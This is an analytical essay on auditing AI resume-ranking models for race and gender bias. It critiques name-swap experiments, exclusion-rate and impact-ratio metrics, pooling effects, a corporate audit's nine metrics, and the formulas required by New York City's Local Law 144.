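In this experiment, every resume competed against 79 copies of itself, whereas an employer normally receives each resume once. This difference affects what we can conclude from the shortlist.

Suppose every Black name lowers a teacher's score by 0.002. The three best resumes score 0.850, 0.840 and 0.830 with White names, and 0.848, 0.838 and 0.828 with Black names. The 160 shortlist places go to all 80 copies of each of the two best resumes. The shortlist has 80 Black and 80 White names, so the impact ratio is 1, although the ranker penalises every Black name.

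Suppose the third resume is nearly as good as the second and scores 0.839 with a White name. The first 80 places still go to copies of the best resume. The next 40 go to the White-named copies of the second resume and the last 40 to the White-named copies of the third, because the Black-named copies of the second score only 0.838. The shortlist now has 120 White names and 40 Black names, an impact ratio of 0.33. The penalty is still 0.002, so the change comes entirely from how close together the scores near the cutoff are.

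A more realistic design would give each resume one name at random, shortlist two of the 20 teachers, and repeat this many times. In the second example, the best resume would always get a place, and half the time it would have a White name. The other place would go to a White name unless the second and third resumes both had Black names, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, 1.25 of the two places would go to White names and 0.75 to Black names, an impact ratio of 0.6. The pool of copies exaggerates the disadvantage in this example, but it may not in every case.

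### Three million comparisons of 80 names

Wilson and Caliskan say their results draw on more than three million comparisons. Pairing each resume with the job descriptions for its own occupation gives 39,814 pairs, and repeating each pair with every name brings the total to 3.19 million. But these comparisons reuse only 554 resumes, 571 job descriptions and 80 names.

The chi-square test assumes that each place on a shortlist is an independent draw, but these places are no more independent than the pairs of biographies in Yadav's first analysis. Wilson and Caliskan defend the test on the grounds that it needs at least five observations and they had at least 160 per test, but a large enough sample doesn't make the places independent. A correction equivalent to Yadav's would use one score per name, leaving 40 Black and 40 White names to compare.

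The error can make a difference between groups look stronger or weaker than it is. Repeated names can make a chance difference look certain, while complete sets of 80 copies pull the counts towards equality. The 27 tests also share the same names and three related models, so 23 results in the same direction are much weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be.

### Significant tests and the size of a disadvantage

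The 85.1% figure describes how often White names had a statistically significant lead, and that lead could be very small. The shortlists for all 99 accounting job descriptions would have 105,336 places when combined. A 50.4% to 49.6% split of those places would be significant (χ² = 6.7), but its impact ratio would be 0.98. An 89 to 71 split of a single 160-place shortlist would not be significant (χ² = 2.0), although its impact ratio of 0.798 would fall just below the four-fifths threshold.

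Wilson and Caliskan chart the differences in selection rates but do not give the values, so a reader can't calculate exact impact ratios from the paper. They do report which group was selected more often, and that the differences grew when the resumes contained only a name and a job title.

Even the researchers' own summary for the Brookings Institution blurs this distinction. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) wrote that Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with Black women's, and "0% of the time" compared with White men's. The second figure means that White men's names had a significant lead in all 27 tests. It doesn't show how many places Black men's names took, although read literally it would mean that no Black man ever made a shortlist that included White men.

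### Less common White names reversed the result

The result about name frequency is the most important one for anyone designing an audit. The White names in the main experiment occur about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in Dolma, a public three-trillion-token collection of text for training language models. Wilson and Caliskan chose this ratio because the US has about 5.5 times as many White people as Black people.

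They then replaced the 40 White names with 40 less common ones and kept the Black names unchanged. Black names were now ahead in 14 of the 27 tests and White names in only 6, although the resumes with Black names had the same similarity scores as before. The differences among White names were therefore large enough to outweigh the difference between races in the main experiment. The result is also some evidence against the idea that the models treat White as a default, since less common White names should then have kept their lead.

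The argument for using the more common White names is that they are meant to reflect a real applicant pool. If White applicants tend to have more common names and the ranker scores common names higher, Black applicants lose interviews even if the model has no separate association with race. Adverse impact concerns that outcome, whatever its cause. An auditor who equalises name frequency removes part of the disadvantage before measuring it.

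But the main experiment only roughly imitates an applicant pool. It gives Huey as much weight as John, although employers must receive many more applications from Johns. A population 5.5 times as large may also have a greater variety of names, so each name may be less than 5.5 times as common. Weighting each name by how many applicants have it would be more realistic.

Comparing names of equal frequency is better for finding the cause. It estimates whether a Black applicant does worse than a White applicant with an equally familiar name, which is closer to the question of unequal treatment. But less common White names differ in other ways too. Wilbert, Mildred and Ernie may suggest an older applicant, and the list of White women's names includes Elmer, which is usually a man's name.

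An audit should probably report both estimates. A ranker that fails only when the White names are more common than the others may still cause adverse impact, but removing names before the embedding step could be enough to fix it. If the ranker also fails when the names are equally common, familiarity alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

### Frequency does not explain everything

Wilson and Caliskan list how often each name occurs in Dolma, so readers can check how well the groups match in frequency. The table gives the median frequency for each group of 20 names.

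| Group | Examples | Median occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | Monique, Keisha, Latoya | 0.50 million |
| Black men | Jamal, Tyrone, Darnell | 1.83 million |
| White women, main experiment | Sarah, Jane, Erin | 10.1 million |
| White men, main experiment | John, Kevin, Brent | 10.1 million |
| White women, less common names | Katie, Brittany, Mildred | 1.83 million |
| White men, less common names | Daniel, Randall, Wilbert | 1.80 million |

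The "equal frequency" comparison equalizes name frequency only for men. The less common White names closely match the Black men's names in frequency, but they are still nearly four times as frequent as the Black women's names.

The table is also evidence against name frequency as the whole explanation. Black women's names are the rarest, yet they were ahead of Black men's names in 18 of 27 tests. In the main experiment, White women's names were about 20 times as frequent as Black women's names, and White men's names were 5.5 times as frequent as Black men's names. If rarity were the main cause, Black women should have had the larger racial disadvantage, but Black men did.

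The counts are crude because they include every occurrence of the word. Most of the 281 million occurrences of "May" must be the month or the verb, and many of those of "Kenya", "Virginia", "Grant" and "Hope" are not first names. Counts of full names are very different. "John Williams", also the name of a famous film composer, occurs 643,330 times in Dolma, and "Mohammad Williams" occurs three times. Every resume began with the full name, so full-name frequency might matter too, but Wilson and Caliskan did not match the groups on it.

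The list of Black men's names includes Mohammad, Abdul and Ahmad. Some of the disadvantage attributed to race could therefore reflect associations with religion or national origin. Reporting results for each name would show whether these three accounted for much of the disadvantage.

Auditors can also choose names by how strongly they signal a group. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used an OpenAI embedding model to find names that lay close to phrases such as "Arab person" and far from equivalent phrases for other groups. The study argues that frequency alone can't identify such names, because many common names belong to several groups. This method produces clear signals, but it would be partly circular in an audit of an embedding ranker, because an embedding model would have picked the names that embedding models associate most strongly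 with a group. Applicants with more ambiguous names might face a smaller effect.

### When any change of name moves the score

A name swap can change the score for reasons unrelated to race. Kong (2026) tested this in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* with ColBERTv2, a search model that keeps a separate vector for each token and adds up the best matches. The queries had the form "Who is an experienced doctor?", and most of the documents were short invented profiles.

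Kong found that swapping one first name for another changed the score by 11.4% on average, compared with 13.7% for invented strings of letters and 1.5% for numerals. The model was therefore about as sensitive to meaningless strings as to names, although the comparison used only five pairs of each kind.

Kong also tried to predict each name's effect from the effects of the other 59 names. For the part of the score that came from grammatical words such as "who" and "is", race and gender together accounted for 11% of the variation between names, and short letter sequences for 13%. For the parts that came from the profession and the word "experienced", race and gender did not help predict the effect. Most of the variation was specific to individual names, so a result based on 20 names per group could change with a different 20.

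ColBERTv2 works differently from a ranker with one vector per resume, and Kong ran it in a non-standard way, so the percentages don't apply to such rankers. The control can still be used with them. Wilson and Caliskan compared Black names with White names, but comparing two sets of White names with the same frequency would have shown how large a gap can arise without any difference in race.

Studies that use names to test chat models for bias have had similar problems. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. It also cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons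 remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

### Resumes with only a name and a job title

Wilson and Caliskan also cut each resume down to the applicant's name and job title. The share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all the additional differences favoured women. In the race tests, the share favouring White names fell from 85.1% to 62.9%, while the share favouring Black names rose from 8.6% to 33.3%.

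The researchers attribute this to the name making up more of a short text and so having more influence on the vector. The pool of copies probably adds to the effect. Without their work histories, the resumes in an occupation differ in little except the name, so names determine nearly all of the top 10%.

This could matter for recent graduates, whose resumes tend to be short, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Wilson and Caliskan tested full resumes, which averaged 1,154 tokens before truncation, and a name and title alone, but nothing in between, so results for a half-page resume might resemble either.

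### Putting gender back into a model's training data

Yu and colleagues trained their models on recruiters' past decisions and normally removed gender from the resumes. For one analysis, they put it back and measured the share of men in the top 10 for each job.

They did this with two training methods that used different examples of resumes that don't match a job. The older method included resumes that recruiters had rejected. The newer one used "runner-up" resumes, which an earlier version of the model had placed in about the top 3% to 4% of matches.

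| Non-matching examples | Men in top 10, without gender | Men in top 10, with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected resumes | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Runner-up resumes | 66.7% | 69.7% |

Adding gender widened the gap between men's and women's shares by about 10 percentage points with the older method and 6 with the newer one. The rankings shifted even though only about 15% of the resumes stated a gender, which applicants gave voluntarily. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

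Men wrote 72% of the resumes in the dataset, so the high share of men selected is not in itself evidence of bias. If the candidates for the test jobs had the same mix, women's selection rate would be 0.83 times men's in the worst of the four cases and higher than men's in the other three. These averages could still hide large gaps in particular industries, because the balance of men and women varied widely across industries.

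Yu and colleagues suggest that runner-up resumes reduce the gap because gender doesn't reliably distinguish them from the successful ones, so the model learns to rely less on gender. The lesson for employers is to keep gender out of the training data, although redacted resumes still contain clues to it.

### Newer models and other languages

No published study seems to have repeated Wilson and Caliskan's full experiment on current embedding models. This gap matters because the newer chat models that Gao and colleagues tested no longer favoured White names, and nobody knows whether embedding models have changed in the same way.

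The closest recent work tests grammatical gender. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on invented freelancer profiles from the marketplace Malt. They made a second version of 669 profiles, changing only the pronouns, grammatical endings and gendered job titles. They then ranked each version against the same 4,018 competitors, which avoids a pool full of copies.

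In English and Dutch, changing a profile's gender moved it by less than half a place on average with every model. In French, Spanish and German, where job titles and adjectives often have masculine and feminine forms, the average shifts ranged from 80 to 525 places. The table shows their direction for seven of the models on a scale from −1, where all changes favour the masculine version, to 1, where all favour the feminine one.

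| Model | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| E5-large | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.87 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| BGE-M3 | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| PPLX Embed 0.6B | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large | −0.04 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

A French recruiter using E5-base would almost always see a woman's profile ranked below the same profile written in the masculine. Arctic Embed v2 favored neither gender much overall and was also the best of the 11 models at finding suitable freelancers for detailed project descriptions, so accuracy and balance didn't conflict here. But switching the gender of a French profile still moved it by 114 places on average, with rises and falls that roughly cancelled out.

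Most of these shifts happened far below any shortlist. When at least one version of a French profile reached the top 10, both versions did in 20% of cases with E5-base and 83% with Qwen3. These percentages are probably based on a few dozen cases, since each language had only about 134 altered profiles and few would reach the top 10 for any project.

The English result is reassuring about pronouns, but the experiment didn't test names. Jouanneau and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't show that a model is fair.

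### Origin, age and disability

Yashwant and colleagues tested more kinds of demographic signal on a fine-tuned version of Google's EmbeddingGemma. They used 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs and made nine versions of each candidate, altered to combine several traits. One version described a young woman of North African origin who lived far from the job, spoke French and Arabic, and had a disability.

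They report impact ratios of 0.84 to 0.92, all above the four-fifths threshold, but these figures are the share of the original top 10 who stayed there after the change, not ratios of selection rates. At 0.84, an average of 1.6 of the ten lost their places to other candidates with the same added traits. Selection rates were equal by design, because each altered version competed only with others of the same kind and exactly ten of the 100 candidates made the top 10 every time.

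Average scores rose slightly for all nine versions, by 0.0013 to 0.0074, with the largest increase for an older woman with a disability, so there was no average penalty for any of the combinations in this test. A penalty for one trait could still have been offset by a bonus for another, because the effects of age, language and disability can't be separated when all three change together.

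## Experiments on how far one resume moves when a detail changes

Changing the names on resumes can change who makes a shortlist, even if the shortlist still has equal numbers of men and women. Impact ratios and chi-square tests miss this because they are based on how many people are selected from each group. To detect it, an auditor has to change a detail on a resume and check how that resume's rank changes.

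### Ten resumes and four interviews

In the invented example below, ten people apply and the top four get an interview. The auditor ranks the resumes, then gives every applicant a name of the other gender and ranks them again.

| Resume | First name | Score | Rank | New first name | New score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman's | 0.848 | 1 | man's | 0.847 | 1 |
| 2 | man's | 0.845 | 2 | woman's | 0.841 | 6 |
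| 3 | woman's | 0.844 | 3 | man's | 0.840 | 7 |
| 4 | man's | 0.843 | 4 | woman's | 0.842 | 5 |
| 5 | woman's | 0.842 | 5 | man's | 0.845 | 2 |
| 6 | man's | 0.841 | 6 | woman's | 0.844 | 3 |
| 7 | woman's | 0.839 | 7 | man's | 0.839 | 8 |
| 8 | man's | 0.838 | 8 | woman's | 0.843 | 4 |
| 9 | woman's | 0.835 | 9 | man's | 0.837 | 9 |
| 10 | man's | 0.831 | 10 | woman's | 0.828 | 10 |

Women's names take two of the four places in both rankings, so the impact ratio is 1 each time. The average change in score is zero, both for the resumes that went from a man's name to a woman's and for those that went the other way. But the applicants with resumes 2, 3 and 4 have lost their interviews.

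The exclusion rate measures this loss:

exclusion rate = shortlisted resumes that fall below the cutoff after the change / all shortlisted resumes

Here the rate is 3/4, or 75%. A ranker that ignored names would have a rate of zero. The rate doesn't depend on how far a resume falls, so a drop from fourth place to fifth counts as much as a drop from fourth to four hundredth.

### Four commercial models and 154 job posts

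*Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) introduced the exclusion rate and applied it to four commercial embedding models: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 and Mistral's mistral-embed. Goldfarb-Tarrant works for Cohere, whose model did best on one of the study's two measures and worst on the other.

The study used two sets of resumes. A Cohere chat model wrote 525 of them for 21 professions, using real resumes, mostly from people in technology and academia, as templates. The other 1,175 came from a public collection of less tidy resumes in 24 fields, including construction and fitness. The researchers chose 154 detailed LinkedIn job posts, seven for each of 11 professions in the first set and 11 fields in the second. They gave each resume the surname Williams and a first name from one of four lists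 of 100 names each (Black women, White women, Black men and White men).

Changing the name on chat-written resumes to one associated with another race or gender pushed 45.75% of the top five below the cutoff, averaged over the four models. Longer shortlists were more stable, but even with a cutoff of 100, every model excluded more than 12% of the shortlist. Averaged over all cutoffs, changing the gender of the name excluded 31.78% of shortlisted chat-written resumes and 25.47% of shortlisted resumes from the public collection.

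The researchers suggest that the chat-written resumes moved more because they were mostly about technology and overlapped in content. If so, the 46% rate depends partly on the applicants, and the same model could produce a much lower rate for an employer with 30 very different applicants, whose scores lie farther apart.

### Which names each model favoured

The favoured group differed between models. For each of the 77 job posts paired with the chat-written resumes, the researchers put all four versions of each resume into one pool, took the top 10%, and noted which group had the most places. With Cohere's model, White women led in 37 job posts and Black men in 3. With Mistral's, White men led in 56 and White women in 4. If names made no difference, each group would lead in about 19.

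The exclusion rate also depends on the direction of the change. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63.28% of the top five, while changing a woman's name to a man's removed 27.93%. The other three models excluded more resumes when a woman's name became a man's, which suggests that they favoured women. Those three also excluded more resumes when a White name became a Black one than the reverse.

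In the ten-resume example, all the names changed at once, so everyone who lost a place made room for someone else, and reversing the change would exclude the same number of people. A gap of 35 percentage points can arise only if each altered resume competes against resumes that keep their original names. This is closer to an applicant's position, since an applicant who changes their own name does not change anyone else's.

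Mistral's model was again the exception on race, excluding more resumes when a Black name became a White one. This result can be reconciled with the 56 job posts led by White men if the model preferred White names among men and Black names among women. Race and gender interacted in a similar way in Wilson and Caliskan's experiment.

The researchers then told the chat model to adopt a given race and gender and write sections on awards, volunteering and clubs for the chat-written resumes. It made a product manager named Latoya a mentor at Black Girls Code and one named Heather a mentor at Girls Who Code. Compared with changing only the name, changing both the name and these sections raised the exclusion rate by 16.41 percentage points for changes from White to Black and 2.90 points for Black to White. The increases were 9.35 points for men to women and 8.06 points for women to men.

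An employer who removes names would still leave these sections in. But they are a less exact test than names. The chat model wrote different achievements for each group, so some of the 16-point increase could reflect how relevant those achievements were to the job.

### How pooling raised 3.66% to 30.68%

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant also repeated Wilson and Caliskan's approach, using a chi-square test to check whether the four groups had equal shares of the top resumes. On average, 3.66% of individual job posts had significantly unequal shares. When they combined the seven posts for each occupation before testing, 30.68% of occupations did.

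The models hadn't become more biased. Suppose a job post has 200 places and the four groups get 57, 52, 48 and 43 of them. An even split would be 50 each, so

χ² = (7² + 2² + 2² + 7²) / 50 = 2.1

With four groups, χ² must exceed 7.8 to be significant. If all seven job posts have exactly this split, combining them multiplies every count by seven and raises χ² to 14.8, while the impact ratio between the lowest and highest groups stays at 43/57 = 0.75. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise attribute the rise mainly to the test's sensitivity to sample size.

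Neither percentage measures how large the inequality was. At the usual 5% significance level, a test flags about 5% of job posts by chance, so 3.66% would normally be no evidence of bias. But a single post may have too few places to reveal a small, consistent preference, and White men led in a long run of posts, which suggests that Mistral's model had such a preference. The pooled test can detect it, but the result is less certain than it appears because the seven posts use the same resumes with the same names. A version that does well for one data analyst job will probably do well for the next.

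Pooling jobs can also hide a bias. If a ranking favours men for one job and women for another, the combined shares may be equal, as they were across the employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment. Pooling records of real hiring decisions carries the same risk.

The models ranked differently on the two measures. OpenAI's smaller model had the most equal group shares, but the two OpenAI models had the highest exclusion rates. Cohere's model had the lowest exclusion rates but the most unequal group shares. A buyer looking for the fairest of the four would first have to decide which measure of fairness to use.

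### Same-group names, typing errors and line breaks

An exclusion rate of 46% seems to show that these models are very sensitive to race and gender. To check, the researchers made three changes that carried no information about either:

- They replaced a name with another from the same group, matched for name frequency in a large collection of training text.
- They replaced ten random characters with neighbouring keys, as a hurried typist might.
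- They replaced every line break with a space.

Replacing a name with another associated with the same race and gender excluded about as many resumes as changing the race or gender associated with the name. For example, replacing Heather with Molly was, on average, about as likely to exclude a resume as replacing Heather with Latoya.

Removing line breaks had a smaller effect for most models, but it made mistral-embed drop 72.76% of its top five. Averaged over all models and cutoffs, removing line breaks excluded 27.98% of shortlisted chat-written resumes, compared with 31.78% for changing gender. On the public collection, the figures were 15.35% and 25.47%. Typing errors generally had less effect than removing line breaks.

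Regression to the mean explains part of this. A resume in the top five usually ranks there partly because some of its details, possibly including the applicant's name, happened to suit the model. Almost any change removes some of that luck, so the resume is more likely to fall than rise, and the exclusion rate counts only falls.

The three controls also change the resume by different amounts. Removing every line break alters the whole document, while a new name alters one word. The same-group swap is therefore the best comparison for a change of race, and the other two mainly show how easily the list can be reordered.

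Chat models have the same weakness. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, rewrote the resumes of 102 invented candidates in different styles and layouts without changing their qualifications. Six small open models scored each resume separately. Changing the presentation changed the outcome of a comparison between two candidates in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases. With keyword matching, the outcome changed in only 4% to 5% of cases, but the rewrites had deliberately kept most of the keywords, and this method gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time.

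### If a typing error matters as much as race

These controls could mean that the models are unstable in general, with names just one of many details that disturb the ranking, or that the models prefer some groups. In their preprint, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant lean towards instability, which they say may largely explain the fairness problems. The December 2025 conference version, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is slightly more cautious, saying that the models "can show" comparable sensitivity to both kinds of change.

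General instability would still harm applicants. Someone who loses an interview because of a line break has been treated arbitrarily, and if many employers use the same model, the same resume could fail at all of them. Instability could also harm particular groups, since applicants who write in a second language may make more typing errors, and those who can't afford help with their resume may have messier layouts. Neither study tested this.

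The two readings call for different remedies. Removing names eliminates their effect, whether it comes from race or from the particular letters, but leaves the sensitivity to layout. Standardising line breaks before embedding would reduce the sensitivity to layout but not to names. Removing only the race-associated directions from the vectors would leave Heather and Molly as far apart as before.

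### Subtracting instability from bias

The simplest way to separate the two is to subtract the exclusion rate for same-group swaps from the rate for swaps between groups:

excess (White → Black) = exclusion (White → Black) − exclusion (White → another White name)

The auditor has to do this separately for each direction. Suppose the exclusion rates are as follows:

| Original name | New name | Exclusion rate | Excess over same-group swap |
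|---|---|---|---|
| White | another White name | 40% | – |
| White | Black | 52% | +12 points |
| Black | another Black name | 40% | – |
| Black | White | 30% | −10 points |

The model gives Black names lower scores, so changing a White name to a Black one excludes more resumes, and changing a Black name to a White one excludes fewer. These effects nearly cancel when averaged, so swaps between groups exclude 41% on average and swaps within groups 40%. An auditor who compared only these averages would conclude that race hardly matters.

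The results for mistral-embed weaken the argument that instability explains most of the problem. Its rates in the two directions are 63.28% and 27.93%. They average 45.6%, almost exactly the overall figure for the four models, so the average doesn't show the model's preference for men's names. A model that was merely unstable would have similar rates in both directions, so instability can't explain a gap of 35 points. All four models seem to be unstable, and at least one also seems to have a strong gender preference.

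The subtraction is only approximate. A resume that would have been excluded after any change of name can't be excluded again because of race, so a group penalty adds fewer exclusions in a very unstable model than in a stable one.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used two further checks in their experiments on chat models, reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. First, they split names of the same race and gender into made-up placebo groups. Any gap between these groups shows how large a difference the audit produces when no demographic difference exists. Second, they planted disparities of known size in the rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places at 0.48 and one of 0.10 places at 0.08, but the margin of error on the second estimate was too wide to rule out zero.

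An auditor of an embedding ranker could do the same by lowering every score in one group by 0.002 and running the audit. If the audit detected no bias, an earlier audit that also detected none would be very weak evidence that the ranker is unbiased.

For chat models, an auditor can also run the same resume twice. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) did this with nearly a million resume summaries, measuring how assertively each summary described the applicant and how subjective its language was. Of the cases in which changing the name made an unusually large difference, 72% to 88% were also unusually unstable when the name stayed the same. This check doesn't work for embedding models, because they produce practically the same vector each time they run on the same text, so an auditor has to compare names from the same group instead.

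Nghiem and colleagues also show that a group-level test can miss how much a name changes an individual applicant's score. When GPT-4o-mini scored full resumes from 1 to 10, the scores differed significantly by race and gender. When it scored applicants using only a one-sentence assessment written by another model, the group differences disappeared, but the share of applicants whose score varied by at least two points depending on the name rose from 5.4% to 14.0%.

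### Stability, distance and direction

Even without pooling, different measures of the same ranking can support opposite conclusions. Jouanneau and colleagues used three measures in their test of grammatical gender. Stability is how often both versions of a profile reach the top 10 when at least one does. Distance is the average number of places between the two versions. Direction runs from −1 (masculine always favoured) to 1 (feminine always favoured). The table shows three of their results where the measures conflict.

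| Model and language | Stability in the top 10 | Average distance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, English | 1.00 | 0.46 places | 0.98 |
| Arctic Embed small, Spanish | 1.00 | 100 places | 0.02 |
| Arctic Embed medium, French | 0.62 | 162 places | −0.03 |

Someone who looked only at the direction of the shifts would reject Qwen3 for English, although its shifts averaged less than half a place. They would also accept the medium Arctic model for French, where a change of gender often decided who reached the top 10. Looking only at distance would rule out the small Arctic model for Spanish, although its shifts were all too far down the ranking to affect the top 10. The perfect stability of that top 10 may also be misleading. Jouanneau and colleagues point out that the model was built for English and may not have detected the Spanish word endings.

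For a shortlist, the measure closest to the decision is how stable the ranking is near the cutoff. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) argue more generally that many bias measures assess a model's predictions but not the decisions people base on them.

### Nine metrics at ManpowerGroup

The ManpowerGroup study of August 2026 calculated nine metrics at once to try to settle the question. Six of its seven authors work for the company, which sells staffing services and has an interest in showing that it can audit such systems. For each of five jobs, they compared the neutral resumes of 100 candidates with the nine altered versions, or treatments. Each metric had a pass mark and zones marked "investigate" and "fail".

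| Metric | Range over the nine treatments | Pass mark | Treatments to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | 0.0013 to 0.0074 | at most 0.02 | 0 |
| Average change in rank, divided by 10 | 0.43 to 0.53 | at most 0.50 | 1 |
| Candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | 1.6% to 3.2% | at most 5% | 0 |
| Share of the top 10 who stay | 84% to 92% | at least 80% | 0 |
| "Impact ratio" | 0.84 to 0.92 | at least 0.80 | 0 |
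| Suitable candidates found in the top 15 | 82% to 88% | at least 80% | 0 |
| Ranking quality in the top 15 | 0.780 to 0.844 | at least 0.80 | 2, plus the neutral baseline |
| Gap in suitable candidates found | 0 to 4 points | at most 10 | 0 |
| Larger of the gaps for suitable and unsuitable candidates | 0 to 4 points | at most 10 | 0 |

The seven metrics that were clean for every treatment contain only three separate results, although Yashwant and colleagues stress that only two of the nine raised concerns and take this as an argument for using many metrics. The "impact ratio" is the same number as the share of the top 10 who stay. The share who enter or leave also follows from that number. If 16% of the top 10 drop out, 1.6 people leave and 1.6 replace them, which is 3.2 out of 100. The last two rows match each other for every treatment, and both restate how far the share of suitable candidates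 found differs from the baseline's 84%.

Ranking quality is measured by nDCG, which is higher when suitable candidates are ranked nearer the top. A suitable candidate counts for 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.25 in fifteenth, and the total is divided by the best total possible. The neutral baseline, with no demographic details added, scored 0.786 and so missed the pass mark of 0.80. The study acknowledges that this miss can't be a finding about bias. Two treatments also missed the mark. One scored 0.793, which is better than the baseline, and the other scored 0.780, which is only 0.006 worse. Comparing each treatment with the baseline instead of a fixed mark would probably have raised no concern about either.

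That leaves one of the four findings that might concern bias. Resumes that described an older woman with a disability moved by 5.33 places on average, and the pass mark was 5. This treatment also had the largest rise in average score and the best ranking quality, so although its candidates moved more than others, the movement doesn't appear to have harmed the suitable ones.

All nine treatments moved candidates by between 4.30 and 5.33 places, although the treatments described very different people. This narrow range looks more like general instability in the ranking than a reaction to particular traits. A language model rewrote every resume to add the demographic details, and rewriting alone can change a rank. The study had no control in which the model rewrote the resumes without adding these details, so nobody can subtract the effect of rewriting.

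Whether a treatment passes also depends on the number of applicants. With 1,000 similar candidates per job instead of 100, the same changes in score would move each resume about ten times as many places, and every treatment would fail the test for average rank change. But even if all ten people on a shortlist were replaced, only 20 of the 1,000 candidates (2%) would have entered or left the top 10, and the treatment would pass on that measure.

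The exclusion rate was 8% to 16%, the share of the top 10 who lost their places. This is much lower than the 46% for the four commercial models, but the shortlists were twice as long, the input had no field for a name, and everyone's details changed at once. The results come from a single run, and the company has not released the resumes or the code. Yashwant and colleagues say that trials must be repeated before anyone relies on such results externally, including for legal purposes.

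The software finally combines all 90 results (nine metrics for the baseline and each treatment) into one risk score:

risk score = (3 × fails + investigations) / (3 × all results)

With no fails and four investigations, the score was 1.5%, which the software labels "low risk". Seven of the 90 results compare the baseline with itself and can never fail. If one treatment failed all nine metrics and everything else passed, the score would be 27/270, or 10%, still labeled "low risk".

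## What legally required bias audits calculate

The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers in the city from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for adverse impact within the past year and a summary of the results is on their website. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets the formulas, so these employers have less freedom than a company that designs its own audit and can choose the metrics and pass marks. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

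The audit mainly calculates impact ratios, usually from the tool's past results. These ratios show whether groups of real applicants fared differently, but not whether a name, a hobby or a career break caused the difference.

### Which rankers the law covers

The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The rule's examples of such output include a list of candidates ranked by how well their cover letters match the job description, which is very close to what an embedding ranker produces. Software that only turns a PDF into text is exempt.

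Whether the rule applies also depends on how much the employer relies on the output. It applies if the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer who combines a similarity score with a recruiter's rating needs an audit if the score has 51% of the weight, but not if each has 50%.

Many recruiters open resumes in ranked order and stop when they have enough good candidates. Nobody opens the resume in 400th place, so the ranking alone eliminates that candidate. The employer could still argue that no audit is necessary because a person makes every decision.

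The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes searches of a resume bank for people to contact from the audit requirement. A ranker needs an audit if it scores the resume of an accountant who applied for a specific job, but not if it leaves her out when searching a database for accountants to invite.

The law applies to jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time and to remote jobs attached to one. It also applies to employment agencies in the city.

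### Who may audit, and with whose data

An auditor cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor cannot work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, and a vendor can hire one and collect its customers' data for the audit. Like a financial auditor, the auditor may then hope that the company whose product it is testing will hire it again next year. The employer remains legally responsible for having an audit done.

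The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. The records can come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. A firm with 50 applicants can add them to a vendor's pool of 500,000 and publish the pool's impact ratios, even though its own applicants make up about 0.01 per cent of the data. The agency doesn't require the employers in a pool to be hiring for similar jobs, so pooling can hide adverse impact at one employer.

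If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The agency has not defined that phrase or set standards for test data, but the published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. An auditor could use name-swapped resumes like those of Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, making the audit a correspondence study. The rule would also allow an auditor to use a few hundred artificial resumes that happen to suit the tool.

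Auditors may not infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity from a name or with software. This avoids a circular test in which one model infers applicants' groups and another ranks the applicants. But the audit then covers only applicants who stated their demographics. The auditor has to report how many applicants were "unknown", but the rule doesn't limit that number. If 80% of applicants skip the question, the published ratios describe only the other 20%, who may differ from the rest.

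### Selection rates and scoring rates

The rule has two formulas. For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios from the selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate:

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median of the whole sample / all members of the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest scoring rate of any group

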